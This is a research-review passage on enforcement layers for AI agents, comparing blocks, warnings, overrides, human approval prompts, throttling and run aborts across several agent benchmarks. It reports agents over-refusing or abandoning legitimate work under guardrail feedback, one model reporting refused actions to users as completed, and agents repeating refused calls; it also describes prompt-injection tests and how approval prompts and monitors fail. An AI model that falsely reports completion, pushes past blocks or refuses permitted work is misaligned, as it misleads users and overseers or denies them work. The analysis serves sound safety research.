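The audit's standard is also imperfect, because a reference solution is only one way to do a task. Zhang and colleagues found a case in which their layer refused a flight change that the reference solution also includes. The refusal was right, because the agent had proposed the change before upgrading the ticket to a class that allows changes.

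The baggage check's results show a weakness in the argument that false alarms do little harm when they only block a call. In 40 of its 42 refusals, the check blocked a write that the reference solution includes. If no other permitted call has the same effect, the agent keeps its earlier work but still can't finish the task.

Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly such errors add up. In a simulated purchasing project, the agent had to carry out each step once, in a permitted order, when the user asked for it. The layer kept its own record of the steps and refused any action that conflicted with it. With an accurate record, the agent completed 98% of the projects without a mistake. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the record, success fell to 72% at an average of about 0.8 errors per project, 41% at 1.9 and 6% at 6.5. One unfinished step marked as finished was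 enough to make a project fail. The layer also told the agent at each turn what the record implied, so bad advice rather than refusals may have caused some of these failures.

The same simulation showed that the agent must learn of a refusal immediately. In one setting, the layer refused an action but did not notify the agent until the next turn. In its replies to the user, Qwen3.6-35B reported 70 of 86 refused actions as completed. When the layer notified the agent in the same turn, the agent reported none of 89 refused actions as completed. The rate of successful projects stayed the same. A layer that returns the refusal as the result of the call avoids these false reports.

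### Tools that enforce their own rules

A block adds little when the tool already refuses forbidden changes. Reddy and colleagues tested this on eight of τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools largely enforce the rules themselves. If an agent tries to cancel an order that is no longer pending, for instance, the tool can reject the call and return an error. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without added checks and 37 of 64 with them, and the interval for the difference includes zero. They attribute most of the drop to a bug in their checks, which refused corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

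A second control used BFCL, a benchmark for function calling. A check that the called function existed never fired in 200 tasks, and the success rate was 52.5% without the check and 51.0% with it. Bad calls in BFCL usually produce an error anyway.

These controls are not evidence against blocking itself, because a self-enforcing tool also blocks. It refuses the call, returns an error and lets the agent continue. Reddy and colleagues recommend either skipping the redundant check or building the rule into the tool. Building it into the tool also protects the database from other programs that use the tool, but only an operator who can change the tool can do this. For tools that belong to somebody else, a separate layer may be the only option.

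It is hard to say how common policy-permissive tools are outside the airline tasks. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark that combined such tools with tasks that tempt an agent to break the rules, but found none. The closest was WorkBench, which simulates office work and has permissive tools. However, its users are cooperative, and only one of five checks ever fired in a trial. Both positive results on blocking therefore come from the same simulated airline.

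A layer also needs a policy for when its own checks crash. In the airline experiment, if a check failed with a software error, the layer recorded the error and let the write through. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that a bug in a check would not block legitimate work. As a result, an unexpected input that crashes the cancellation check lets that call through even if the rules forbid it. The layer could instead refuse the write whenever a check crashes, but this would also block legitimate writes. Refusing seems better for payments and cancellations, where a wrong write can do more harm than a delayed one.

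## The case for warnings and overrides, by the agent or by a person

People write rules before they know which cases the rules will have to cover, so even a careful rule sometimes forbids the right action. A bad rule, like the airline's baggage check, can be wrong nearly every time it fires. A plain block offers no way around these mistakes, while an override lets someone who knows more about the case go ahead.

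*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. A rule holds any transfer to a person who is not a verified family member and asks the user to confirm it. If Bob is the user's son, the money goes through without confirmation. If he is a friend, the rule holds a legitimate payment because the person who wrote the rule could not have known about him, but the user can confirm the transfer in seconds.

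Either the agent or a person can have the power to override a rule. The agent has the whole task in its context and responds at once, but it is what the rule is meant to restrain. A person may know things that appear nowhere in the agent's trace, such as who someone named in the task is. But people are slower, and they may stop reading override requests carefully.

### When the agent can override a rule

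Elkoussy and Perez counted how often agents used an override. They ran seven models 360 times each under block-and-warn, which refuses a call but lets an exact repeat through. The tasks prescribed a procedure, such as calling one arithmetic tool for even numbers and another for odd ones. They classed a warning as "insisted" if the agent repeated the refused call on its next turn, and as "listened" if it abandoned the call.

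| Type of rule | Enforcement events | Resolved | Insisted | Insisted, as a share of resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which branch to take | 1,213 | 1,201 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Arguments given in the prompt | 61,111 | 59,208 | 2,492 | 4.2% |
| Order of the calls | 62,811 | 62,051 | 680 | 1.1% |
| Number of calls | 10,088 | 9,695 | 50 | 0.5% |
| All | 135,223 | 132,155 | 3,224 | 2.4% |

The percentages in the paper are slightly lower because they divide by all events, including the 3,068 that ended neither way.

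These figures seem to favour letting agents override, since they rarely did so. They insisted most often on arguments from the prompt, where they could see the text and may have had better grounds to disagree.

The totals are hard to square with the agents' budgets, though. They average about 54 events per run, but the agents were allowed only 20 to 60 tool calls, or 40 on average. One model, Gemma-4-26B, produced roughly 96,000 events, or 267 per run. Either refused calls don't use up the budget, or a single call can produce several events by breaking several constraints. Elkoussy and Perez do not explain how they counted events. If one call can produce several, 2.4% is not the share of refused calls that agents repeated.

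The average also mostly reflects Gemma-4-26B, which produced about 71% of the events and, without enforcement, was the least accurate of the seven models. The other six averaged about 18 events per run.

It is also unclear how many of the refusals were right. Rules about arguments and order produced 92% of the events. In AgentLTL, an argument rule is satisfied once some call has used the required arguments, and an order rule is satisfied once the required calls appear somewhere in the trace in the right order. A later call can always satisfy either rule, so neither has a bad prefix, and by AgentLTL's own test the layer should not enforce them during the run. Either the live check applies stricter versions of these rules, or it refuses calls in runs that could still have satisfied them. In the second case, an agent that drops the refused call may be giving up a correct step, which an override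 is meant to prevent.

### Dropping a call without repairing the mistake

A "listened" event means only that the agent did not repeat the call. If the layer refuses an unscanned upload to the `client` folder and the agent then tries the `archive` folder, the first warning counts as listened, although the second upload breaks the same rule. The warning would also count as listened if the agent skipped the upload or announced that it had finished. To repair the mistake, the agent would have to scan the file and then upload it.

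Gemma-4-26B gave way to nearly every warning about arguments and order but solved no more tasks. It insisted on at most about 3% of its events of those types, a figure that assumes every such insisted event came from this model. Its compliance score rose from 0.617 without enforcement to 0.717 under block-and-warn, while its share of correct answers fell from 32.5% to 30.0%.

The counts also do not separate justified overrides from unjustified ones. In Zhang and colleagues' airline test, an override brought no clear gain over a plain block, but the rules seemed accurate, so the agent probably had few false blocks to correct. An override might help more with a check as poor as the baggage one, provided the agent knows it can override, because an agent that takes the warning for a final refusal has no reason to repeat the call.

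### Asking a person

AgentSpec, the system that Wang, Poskitt and Sun built, lets the author of each rule choose what happens when the rule fires. A rule names a trigger (such as a transfer), the conditions under which the rule applies, and one or more of four responses:

- `user_inspection` pauses the agent and asks the user whether to proceed.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model that it is about to break a rule and has it plan a corrective action.
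- `invoke_action` carries out a predefined action, such as making a self-driving car keep a greater distance.
- `stop` ends the run.

The same agent can therefore have both strict rules and overridable ones. In the examples, a transfer to a stranger needs the user's approval, while a robot about to pour water onto a laptop must stop.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The rules flagged 333 of the programs that the agent wanted to run. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 (17%) proceed because they could do no harm. For example, the rule on unsafe unpacking had flagged a group of programs that only unpacked a fixed piece of stored data and printed it. If every rule had used `stop`, the run would have ended in all 58 cases.

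The inspectors let through every flagged program in four categories, 58 in total, and none in the others. They could have corrected four rules instead of deciding on each program separately. A record of overrides is useful because it shows which rules people always override, and those rules probably need rewriting. The test is weaker evidence about ordinary users, who have work to finish and may not read each program as carefully as the researchers did.

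In AgentSpec's formal definition, the user can only allow an action or refuse it, which ends the run, so the user can't send the agent back to try something else. Some later tools offer more choices. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) maps the options in current products. LangChain lets the user approve a call, edit its arguments or reject it. Devin, a coding agent, lets the user review a plan and comment on it, so one decision can cover many steps.

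An edited call may break a different rule. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for building legal and company rules into an agent's software, therefore sends every edited call back through the checks before the call runs. It also checks the rules that allow no exceptions before it asks a person for approval, so that approval cannot override them.

### How coding agents handle denied actions

The burden of asking for permission is easy to see with coding agents, because so many of their steps edit a file or run a command. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent needs the user's permission for most file edits, shell commands and network access, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead.

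Auto mode is now the default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, its classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

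AgentLTL's soft-block also has a limit of three, but it ends the run at that point, while Claude Code brings in a person, who can tell whether the agent is misbehaving or the classifier is wrong. Claude Code's two limits catch different problems. Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on one step. An agent that alternates between permitted and forbidden actions would never reach that limit, but it would eventually reach the limit of twenty blocks in total. Anthropic doesn't report how often the agent finds a safer way, so it is hard to say how many blocks end with a question to the user.

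Users can also supply the missing context before the run. Anthropic lets them describe their environment in the classifier's settings, including which cloud project a task uses and which identity it runs under. The classifier blocks requests for the host machine's own credentials until users name that identity. One line in the settings can therefore replace many overrides, but someone has to know in advance that the agent will need those credentials.

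Other coding agents reduce the number of questions in different ways. OpenAI's Codex runs operations inside a sandbox (a restricted area of the computer) without asking, and interrupts the user only when an operation would cross its boundary. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI also let users approve a single action or grant permission for a session or longer. Longer permission saves time, but it also covers actions that the user has not yet seen. Several practitioners in the study had agents that did more than asked while staying inside the permitted workspace.

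### How people answer approval prompts

A person's approval protects against a bad action only if that person would reject it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured how often people do. Participants saw prompts for actions in which the agent overreached, and they approved about half of them (371 of 745). The rate depended on how the permissions worked:

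| Condition | Overreaching actions shown in prompts | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | 238 | 96 (40.3%) |
| Automatic mode | 308 | 142 (46.1%) |
| Policy written by the user | 199 | 133 (66.8%) |

The last row includes only actions that a participant's policy had marked "ask", and people may have chosen "ask" for actions they were inclined to allow. The higher rate in that row therefore doesn't prove that writing a policy makes people careless, and the paper describes the comparison as exploratory. Even at the lowest rate, people let through two in five of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

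The evidence that people become less careful with practice is weaker because it is self-reported. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline, so a tool that treats it as growing trust could relax its rules for the wrong reason.

Some people stop answering prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some products call "YOLO mode", because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of them also among the 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. The reports cover only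 things that went wrong, so they don't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

Better prompts would help with the second problem. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A rule about a sequence of calls is even harder to judge from one call. If the user sees only a request to upload `report.pdf`, they can't tell that the agent never scanned the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares several prompt designs, and its conventional one omits the call's arguments, the rule at issue and the agent's earlier actions, all of which the reviewer needs to judge an ordering rule.

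The other obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to the exact effect the person sees. On 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, these designs needed an average of 0.75 prompts per task, and the agent completed every task. But the approvers were simulated, so although the result shows that few prompts can be enough, it is still unclear how well people would answer them. The paper also modelled fatigue by assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The best policy depended on how strong this effect was assumed to be, and fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

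Even attentive reviewers need time. Besanson treats the calls waiting for approval as a queue. If λ is the number of calls that arrive per hour, c the number of reviewers and μ the number of calls each reviewer can handle per hour, the average wait is

W = P / (cμ − λ)

where P is the probability that a call has to wait at all. The wait grows very quickly as λ approaches cμ. Besanson's simulation has two reviewers who take six minutes per call and are busy 42% of the time, which gives an average wait of about 77 seconds. With twice as many calls, they would be busy 84% of the time and the average wait would be over 14 minutes.

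That would be too long for Besanson's worked example, which allows ten minutes for a decision on a large purchase. If nobody decides in time, the framework denies the purchase. If it allowed unreviewed purchases, the rule would stop working whenever the reviewers were busy. Denial keeps the rule in force, but it also blocks legitimate purchases that an override would have let through. In Besanson's algorithm, a timeout also ends the run, whereas the agent can plan again after a reviewer refuses.

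### Slowing the agent down

Some violations do little harm individually but more as they accumulate. For these, an enforcement layer can let the call run and then restrict what follows. Besanson calls such rules soft constraints, which the agent may break for a stated penalty. The layer can log the violation, slow the agent down (throttling), or count the violation against the agent's score.

Besanson tested throttling in a simulation of a purchasing agent that handles 1,000 orders and earns its reward by spending as much as possible. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, and first-time suppliers needed a review. Total spending had a soft limit of €475,000 in any 24 hours. When a completed order took spending over that limit, the enforcement layer cut back later spending.

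The agent exceeded the soft limit an average of 98.8 times per 1,000 orders with the throttle, compared with 937.1 times with a rule engine that could block orders and send them for review but had no throttle. The throttle reduced the overruns by 89.5%. In both settings, no order above €50,000 and no first-time supplier got through without the required check.

The comparison was bound to favour the throttle, because the rule engine had no response to the soft limit. Besanson acknowledges this and expects a rule engine with the same throttle to do about as well. The limit was also very tight for this agent. Given the distribution of order sizes, the average order was about €10,100, so roughly 47 orders were enough to reach the limit. Without a throttle, the agent was over it for almost the whole simulation.

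The reported results cover violations, reviews and delay, but not the value of the purchases that the throttle held back. If the company needed those purchases, holding them back did harm that the 89.5% figure doesn't count. The case for throttling is strongest when a single overrun does little harm but a hundred would do a lot, because the agent can keep working while somebody decides whether to raise the limit.

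### Violations that nobody can undo

Any override gives up a plain block's guarantee that a forbidden call never runs. Even at an insistence rate of 2.4%, there were 3,224 insisted events, an average of more than one per run.

An agent is also a poor judge of exceptions when someone is deceiving it. In the airline test with the lying customer, the agent believed the lie, so the context that might have justified an override came from the customer. The agent could then repeat the cancellation in good faith. Asking the customer to approve the cancellation would not help, but a member of the airline's staff could check the booking, provided the pause holds the call until they answer.

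Repeated attempts make a wrong approval more likely. If a reviewer approves 40% of bad requests and each decision is independent, an attacker who can make three requests has a 78% chance of getting at least one through. *Approve What, Exactly?* recommends rate limits and a lockout after repeated denials. These reduce the number of attempts, but the reviewer can still mistakenly approve one of those that remain.

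Whether the loss of the guarantee matters depends on the damage. Besanson uses a simple calculation to show why a penalty cannot replace a strict rule, and it applies equally to overrides. Suppose that breaking a rule brings a gain G if all goes well and a loss M if it does not, and that the probability of the loss is ε. Going ahead is worthwhile on average if

(1 − ε)G − εM > 0, which means ε < G / (G + M)

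If the loss is as large as the gain, an override is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is below one half. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, the chance of harm has to be below about 1%. But for any finite loss, a small enough chance of harm makes the override look worthwhile, so a person or agent who reasons this way will sometimes cause the loss.

A mistaken override can be acceptable when it lets through a duplicate order, because the shop can cancel the order and loses only the cost of doing so. It is much harder to accept when it lets the agent delete a database that has no backup. Overrides therefore suit violations whose damage can be repaired. For irreversible violations, a rule that neither the agent nor the person at the prompt can lift is better, even though it will sometimes block a legitimate action.

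*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a person can decide more sensibly if the prompt makes clear whether the action can be undone. The enforcement layer cannot always determine this from the command, because the same command could run a `setup.py` that installs a package or one that erases a folder. If the layer treats every such command as irreversible, it will block a lot of ordinary work, so it needs to inspect the script or run it where the damage can be reversed.

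## Does ending the run prevent recovery?

An agent can recover from a refusal only if its run continues, so ending runs must prevent some recoveries. Elkoussy and Perez tested soft-block, a setting that ends runs, in the experiments that also produced the counts of overrides. It lowered accuracy for all seven models compared with no enforcement, but the losses ranged from less than one percentage point to 30 points, and some had little to do with recovery.

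### The tasks and the settings

Each task is artificial and gives the agent a written procedure and tools that perform fixed operations on whole numbers but have uninformative names, such as `tool_a`. In one of the simpler tasks, the agent calls `tool_a` with 1, then 2, and so on. It adds each even result to a total, adds double each odd result, and stops once the total reaches a target. If the target is 10 and the tool returns 2 and then 5, the total goes from 2 to 12, which is the correct answer. The agent can't know these answers in advance, so it has to use the tools.

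The twelve templates include loops, branches and lists that the agent must process item by item. Each has five difficulty levels, which lengthen the procedure without changing its form. A correct run takes 2 to 50 tool calls. A program works through each procedure to produce the correct answer and a reference trace, then generates the constraints from that trace.

The three settings were no enforcement, block-and-warn, and soft-block, with its limit of three violations of the same constraint. All three had the same constraints, but without enforcement these were used only to score the finished trace. Each model ran 360 times in each setting, six times for each combination of template and difficulty. The paper describes six trials for each of two random seeds, which would make 720 runs, so the six trials probably cover both seeds.

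A run counts as accurate if the agent returns exactly the right number. The compliance score of a trace τ is

C(τ) = 1 − (total weight of the constraints that τ violates) / (total weight of all constraints)

A constraint on the order of the whole sequence has a weight of 4. Constraints on the order of two calls, or on how often the agent calls a tool, have a weight of 3. Choosing the right branch has a weight of 2, and using the arguments stated in the prompt has a weight of 1.5. Exact arguments, including those the agent has to compute, have a weight of only 1, because one arithmetic mistake can make the arguments of many later calls wrong.

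| Model | Compliance, unenforced | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

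Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block is the worst setting for four of the seven models. On compliance, it is the worst for only three (Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6) and the best for Qwen3.5-397B.

### Why compliance is a poor measure of recovery

An unfinished trace violates constraints on steps that the agent never reached. Suppose a task needs the calls A, B and C in that order. Apart from any constraints on arguments, the constraints are the order of the whole sequence (weight 4), A before B (3), B before C (3), and exactly one call to each tool (3 each). The weights total 19.

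If a false alarm ends the run after A and B, the trace violates the constraint on the whole sequence, the one that puts B before C, and the one that requires a call to C. Their weights add up to 10, so the score is 1 − 10/19, or about 0.47. An agent that calls A, C, B in that order violates only the two constraints on order and scores 1 − 7/19, or about 0.63, which is higher even though the stopped agent made no mistakes.

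This may explain a striking result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It passed 65% of the checks on branches without enforcement and only 21% under soft-block. Elkoussy and Perez take this as a sign that stopping the run disrupts the model's choice of branch. But a branch check passes only if the agent has called the prescribed tool, so a run that ends before the branch fails it automatically. (The paper also describes these rates as conditional on how far the run got, which could mean that they leave out some unreached steps.)

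Another problem is that the constraints used to score a run also determine which calls the layer refuses. If a constraint forbids `tool_c`, the layer refuses every call to it, and the trace satisfies the constraint no matter how often the agent tried to call the tool. Some of the improvement under enforcement therefore comes from the refusals themselves, not from a change in what the agent tries to do. Gemma-4-31B's compliance rose from 0.789 to 0.877 under soft-block, but it got slightly fewer answers right.

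Under soft-block, unfinished traces lower the score and refused calls raise it, so the score can't measure how many recoveries the agents lost. Accuracy is a better measure because the correct answer doesn't depend on the constraints, but a run that ends without an answer counts the same as one that returns a wrong answer. Accuracy therefore overstates the harm of ending the run for an operator who can restart a failed job but might act on a wrong number.

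### Which models lost the most

The table shows accuracy under soft-block and how it compares with the other two settings.

| Model | Accuracy, soft-block | Change from unenforced (points) | Difference from block-and-warn (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 27.5% | −5.0 | −2.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.0% | −0.8 | −41.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 41.9% | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.5% | −23.1 | −46.1 |
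| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.1% | −7.8 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | −30.0 | −6.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.7% | −23.1 | −17.0 |

By this measure, soft-block is the worst setting for five models, though for one of them, Gemma-4-31B, it does worse than no enforcement by only three runs out of 360.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the clearest example of how ending a run can prevent recovery. It answered correctly in 200 of 360 runs without enforcement (55.6%), 283 under block-and-warn (78.6%) and 117 under soft-block (32.5%). Without enforcement, it followed the full sequence of calls in only 12% of checks. Under block-and-warn, that rose to 76%, and the model made about six more calls per run, including both failed attempts and corrective steps. Soft-block ends the run before an agent that would have found the right order on its fourth attempt can make that attempt.

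Warnings also kept some agents from finishing too early, which helps explain why block-and-warn did better than no enforcement. Soft-block also lets the agent continue after the first two violations, but it ends the run at the third. On two of the harder templates, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 37% of answers right without enforcement, 40% with warnings and about 17% with soft-block. Ending runs can therefore do a lot of harm even where warnings hardly help.

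Gemma-4-31B got 50.8% of answers right without enforcement, 91.1% under block-and-warn and 50.0% under soft-block. These figures don't support Elkoussy and Perez's claim that it recovers well under soft-block, which they base on it making slightly more calls than without enforcement. The model may have kept working after refusals, but it got no more answers right than it did without enforcement.

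Qwen3.5-397B is the main counterexample. It answered correctly in 98.9% of runs without enforcement, 91.1% under soft-block and 84.2% under block-and-warn. Ending a run can't by itself produce a correct answer, so something else must explain why soft-block did better than block-and-warn. The two settings send the agent different messages, and only block-and-warn lets it override a refusal. Agents rarely used the override, but a single bad call can make an answer wrong. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since it amounts to 25 runs and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

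These differences between the settings matter for the other models too, because none of the comparisons isolates the effect of ending the run. Isolating it would require a plain block with the same messages as soft-block and no limit on violations.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell the most under enforcement, but lost recovery probably doesn't explain most of the fall. Without enforcement, it gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs while following the full sequence in only 15% of checks. It usually didn't need to recover, because breaking the order didn't harm the arithmetic. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often break the order by making several calls at once when the procedure requires them one at a time. If the order matters for its own sake, as with scanning a file before uploading it, ending such a run may be right even though the answer would have been correct.

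On average, soft-block's accuracy was 15 points below block-and-warn's. Most of that gap comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, and the average gap for the other five models is 3.5 points. The two models with the lowest unenforced accuracy, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-Next-80B, lost little under soft-block because they rarely reached the right answer under warnings either. Elkoussy and Perez also say that stronger models score similarly across the settings because they rarely break a rule at the first attempt. Kimi-K2.6 is an exception, since it was fairly accurate without enforcement but scored 17 points lower under soft-block than under block-and-warn.

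### False alarms and the number of violations allowed

Soft-block may have ended some runs that contained no real violation, because the live check seems to refuse calls in runs that could still have satisfied the constraint. A calculation shows how much a limit of three protects an agent from such mistakes.

Suppose a harmless run has n calls and each call has an independent probability f of raising a false alarm. If the layer ends the run at the m-th alarm, the run survives when it has fewer than m alarms:

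P(run survives) = Σ C(n, k) · fᵏ · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to m − 1

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls out of n. For 40 calls and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the first terms are:

- no alarms: 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 44.6%
- one alarm: 40 × 0.02 × 0.98³⁹ ≈ 36.4%
- two alarms: 780 × 0.02² × 0.98³⁸ ≈ 14.5%

A layer that stops at the first alarm therefore lets about 45% of harmless runs finish, while one that stops at the third lets about 95% finish. AgentLTL's soft-block is even more lenient because it counts violations of each constraint separately. If the 2% false-alarm rate is spread evenly over four constraints, over 99% of harmless runs finish.

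A fixed limit protects harmless runs much less when they are longer. With 400 calls at the same false-alarm rate, only about 1% of harmless runs have fewer than three alarms. An agent that works for hours therefore needs a limit that grows with the number of calls or resets after a period without violations.

The calculation also assumes that one false alarm doesn't make another more likely, which is often untrue. The airline's baggage check, for example, was nearly always wrong. When a check wrongly blocks a call that the task requires, the agent will probably retry the call and the check will probably block it again.

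Suppose the run has 40 separate steps, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm at the first attempt. After an alarm the agent retries the step, and the retry sets off another alarm with probability r. Stopping at the third alarm leaves 95% of runs uninterrupted if r is 0, as before, but 75% if r is 0.5 and 52% if r is 0.9. If every retry sets off another alarm (r = 1), the figure falls to 45%, the same as for stopping at the first alarm, because any first alarm leads to a third.

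False alarms can also cluster in particular runs. Suppose a check raises no false alarms in 95% of runs but misreads an unusual data format in the other 5%, where it wrongly flags 40% of calls. The average false-alarm rate is still 2%, but nearly every affected run has many false alarms. About 95% of runs therefore avoid being stopped by mistake, whether the stop comes at the first alarm or the third. Waiting for the third alarm helps very few runs, whereas fixing the check would prevent the mistaken stops in the other 5%.

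The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggest that violations in AgentLTL's tasks were not independent. Its accuracy under soft-block was between 25% and 38% at every difficulty, compared with 50% to 62% without enforcement. If each call had carried the same independent risk of a violation, soft-block should have lowered accuracy far more on the hardest tasks, which need up to 50 calls, than on the easiest, which need about 3 to 10. The model more likely repeated the same kind of mistake early in the run, whatever the task's length.

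Some checks are also wrong far more than 2% of the time. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a layer that checks, among other things, whether an agent is giving up on a customer too early. On the airline tasks, this check flagged 26% of the hand-offs in runs that had otherwise solved the task, so the researchers switched it off for those tasks. An agent usually needs only one hand-off per run, so if each flag had ended the run, a higher limit would not have helped much.

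### Aborting compared with giving feedback

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared ending the run with sending the agent feedback, using tasks other than AgentLTL's arithmetic. They trained a small language model, TS-Guard, to read the run's history before each tool call and judge whether the call is safe. They then used TS-Guard in LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail system that ends the run when it detects an attack. They also used it in their own system, TS-Flow, which gives the agent TS-Guard's judgment and analysis and lets it revise its plan.

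The agents faced prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions to a legitimate task. Mou and colleagues used AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark with agents for fields such as finance and medicine. ASB's direct attacks put the malicious instruction in the user's request, and its indirect attacks put it in a tool's output. The table gives the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed and, for the two systems, the share of attacks that succeeded.

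| Agent and test | Tasks completed, no guard | Tasks completed, abort | Tasks completed, feedback | Attacks succeeded, abort | Attacks succeeded, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, ASB direct | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o, ASB indirect | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 42.6% | 36.5% | 42.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
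| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB direct | 18.8% | 4.0% | 30.0% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB indirect | 52.3% | 50.0% | 58.1% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

Agents completed more tasks with feedback than with aborting in all six comparisons, by 2 to 26 points. Aborting was safer each time, but by no more than 1.5 points. On these figures, an operator would prefer aborting only if they considered a successful attack much worse than an unfinished task.

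The harm from aborting seems to depend on how much work is left when the run ends. Aborting was most damaging in the direct attacks, where the malicious instruction is present from the start. In ASB's indirect attacks, the instruction arrives in the result of a legitimate tool call, so the agent has often done part of the job before the guard flags the attack. Aborting in these cases scored only one or two points lower than having no guard.

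Feedback also made the runs shorter. GPT-4o averaged 3.8 steps per AgentDojo task with feedback and 6.4 without a guard, probably because it spent less time on the attacker's instructions. It received feedback about once per task, and Qwen2.5-14B about 1.4 times. These low averages suggest that most successful corrections came after one or two interventions, so a limit of three interventions would have spared many of the runs that were aborted at the first alarm.

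The comparison is imperfectly controlled because LlamaFirewall also ran a second detector, PromptGuard2, on the input, so some of its aborts may have come from alarms that TS-Guard would not have raised. TS-Flow also differs from a plain block because it relies on the agent to act on the feedback, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take it in.

The content of the feedback affected both task completion and safety. Under ASB's indirect attacks, Qwen2.5-14B completed 52.5% of tasks when it received only TS-Guard's safety rating, and 26.0% of the attacks succeeded. When it received both the rating and the analysis, the figures were 58.1% and 7.0%. Aborting the run gave 50.0% and 6.5%. Aborting therefore looks better than continuing with only the rating, which raised task completion by just 2.5 points and let four times as many attacks succeed.

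All these tasks contained an attack, so they don't show how often aborting would ruin ordinary work. A rough estimate can be made from TS-Guard's test on recorded AgentDojo runs, which covered 868 safe calls and 352 unsafe ones. The reported scores imply that TS-Guard wrongly flagged about 64 of the safe calls, or 7.4%. If false alarms were independent and as common in ordinary use, a harmless run of five calls would have about a 32% chance of being aborted.

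### When continuing does not lead to recovery

A later test of the same feedback on newer agents was much less encouraging. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, ran Mou and colleagues' system with three newer models on ASB. In the indirect attacks, attack success fell to about 10% or lower for each model, but task success changed as follows:

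| Agent | No guard | ToolSafe's feedback | Sun and colleagues' feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.6% | 16.0% | 61.6% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 57.7% | 10.1% | 75.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 36.4% | 10.2% | 81.3% |

With ToolSafe's feedback, the agents often refused the whole task, including the legitimate part. Gemini-2.5-Pro refused in 92% of runs, compared with 7% without a guard. The guard did not end the run, but when the agent refused, the user was no better off than if the run had been aborted.

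Sun and colleagues blame vague feedback, such as a suggestion to try safer tools. Their system distinguishes tasks that are harmful throughout from tasks that an attacker has contaminated. If the task is harmful, the system has the agent refuse and ends the run. If the task is contaminated, it tells the agent which part of the plan to drop and which goal to keep. With this system, the agents completed most of their tasks, and indirect attacks succeeded 6% to 8% of the time.

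Allowing revisions was not enough to get this result. When Sun and colleagues put Mou and colleagues' detector into their own revision procedure, Gemini-2.5-Pro completed only 13.2% of tasks. This figure comes from one team comparing its own system with a competitor's, and the retest may have left out some of ToolSafe's original feedback. It still shows that an agent may need specific instructions to benefit from being allowed to continue.

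Coding agents also give up on feasible work. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent, and three reviewers judged their effect on 300 runs. In 55 runs (18%), the agent left some legitimate work undone because of the guardrails. According to the paper, the main remaining difficulty is getting the agent to continue safely after a guardrail fires instead of abandoning the task.

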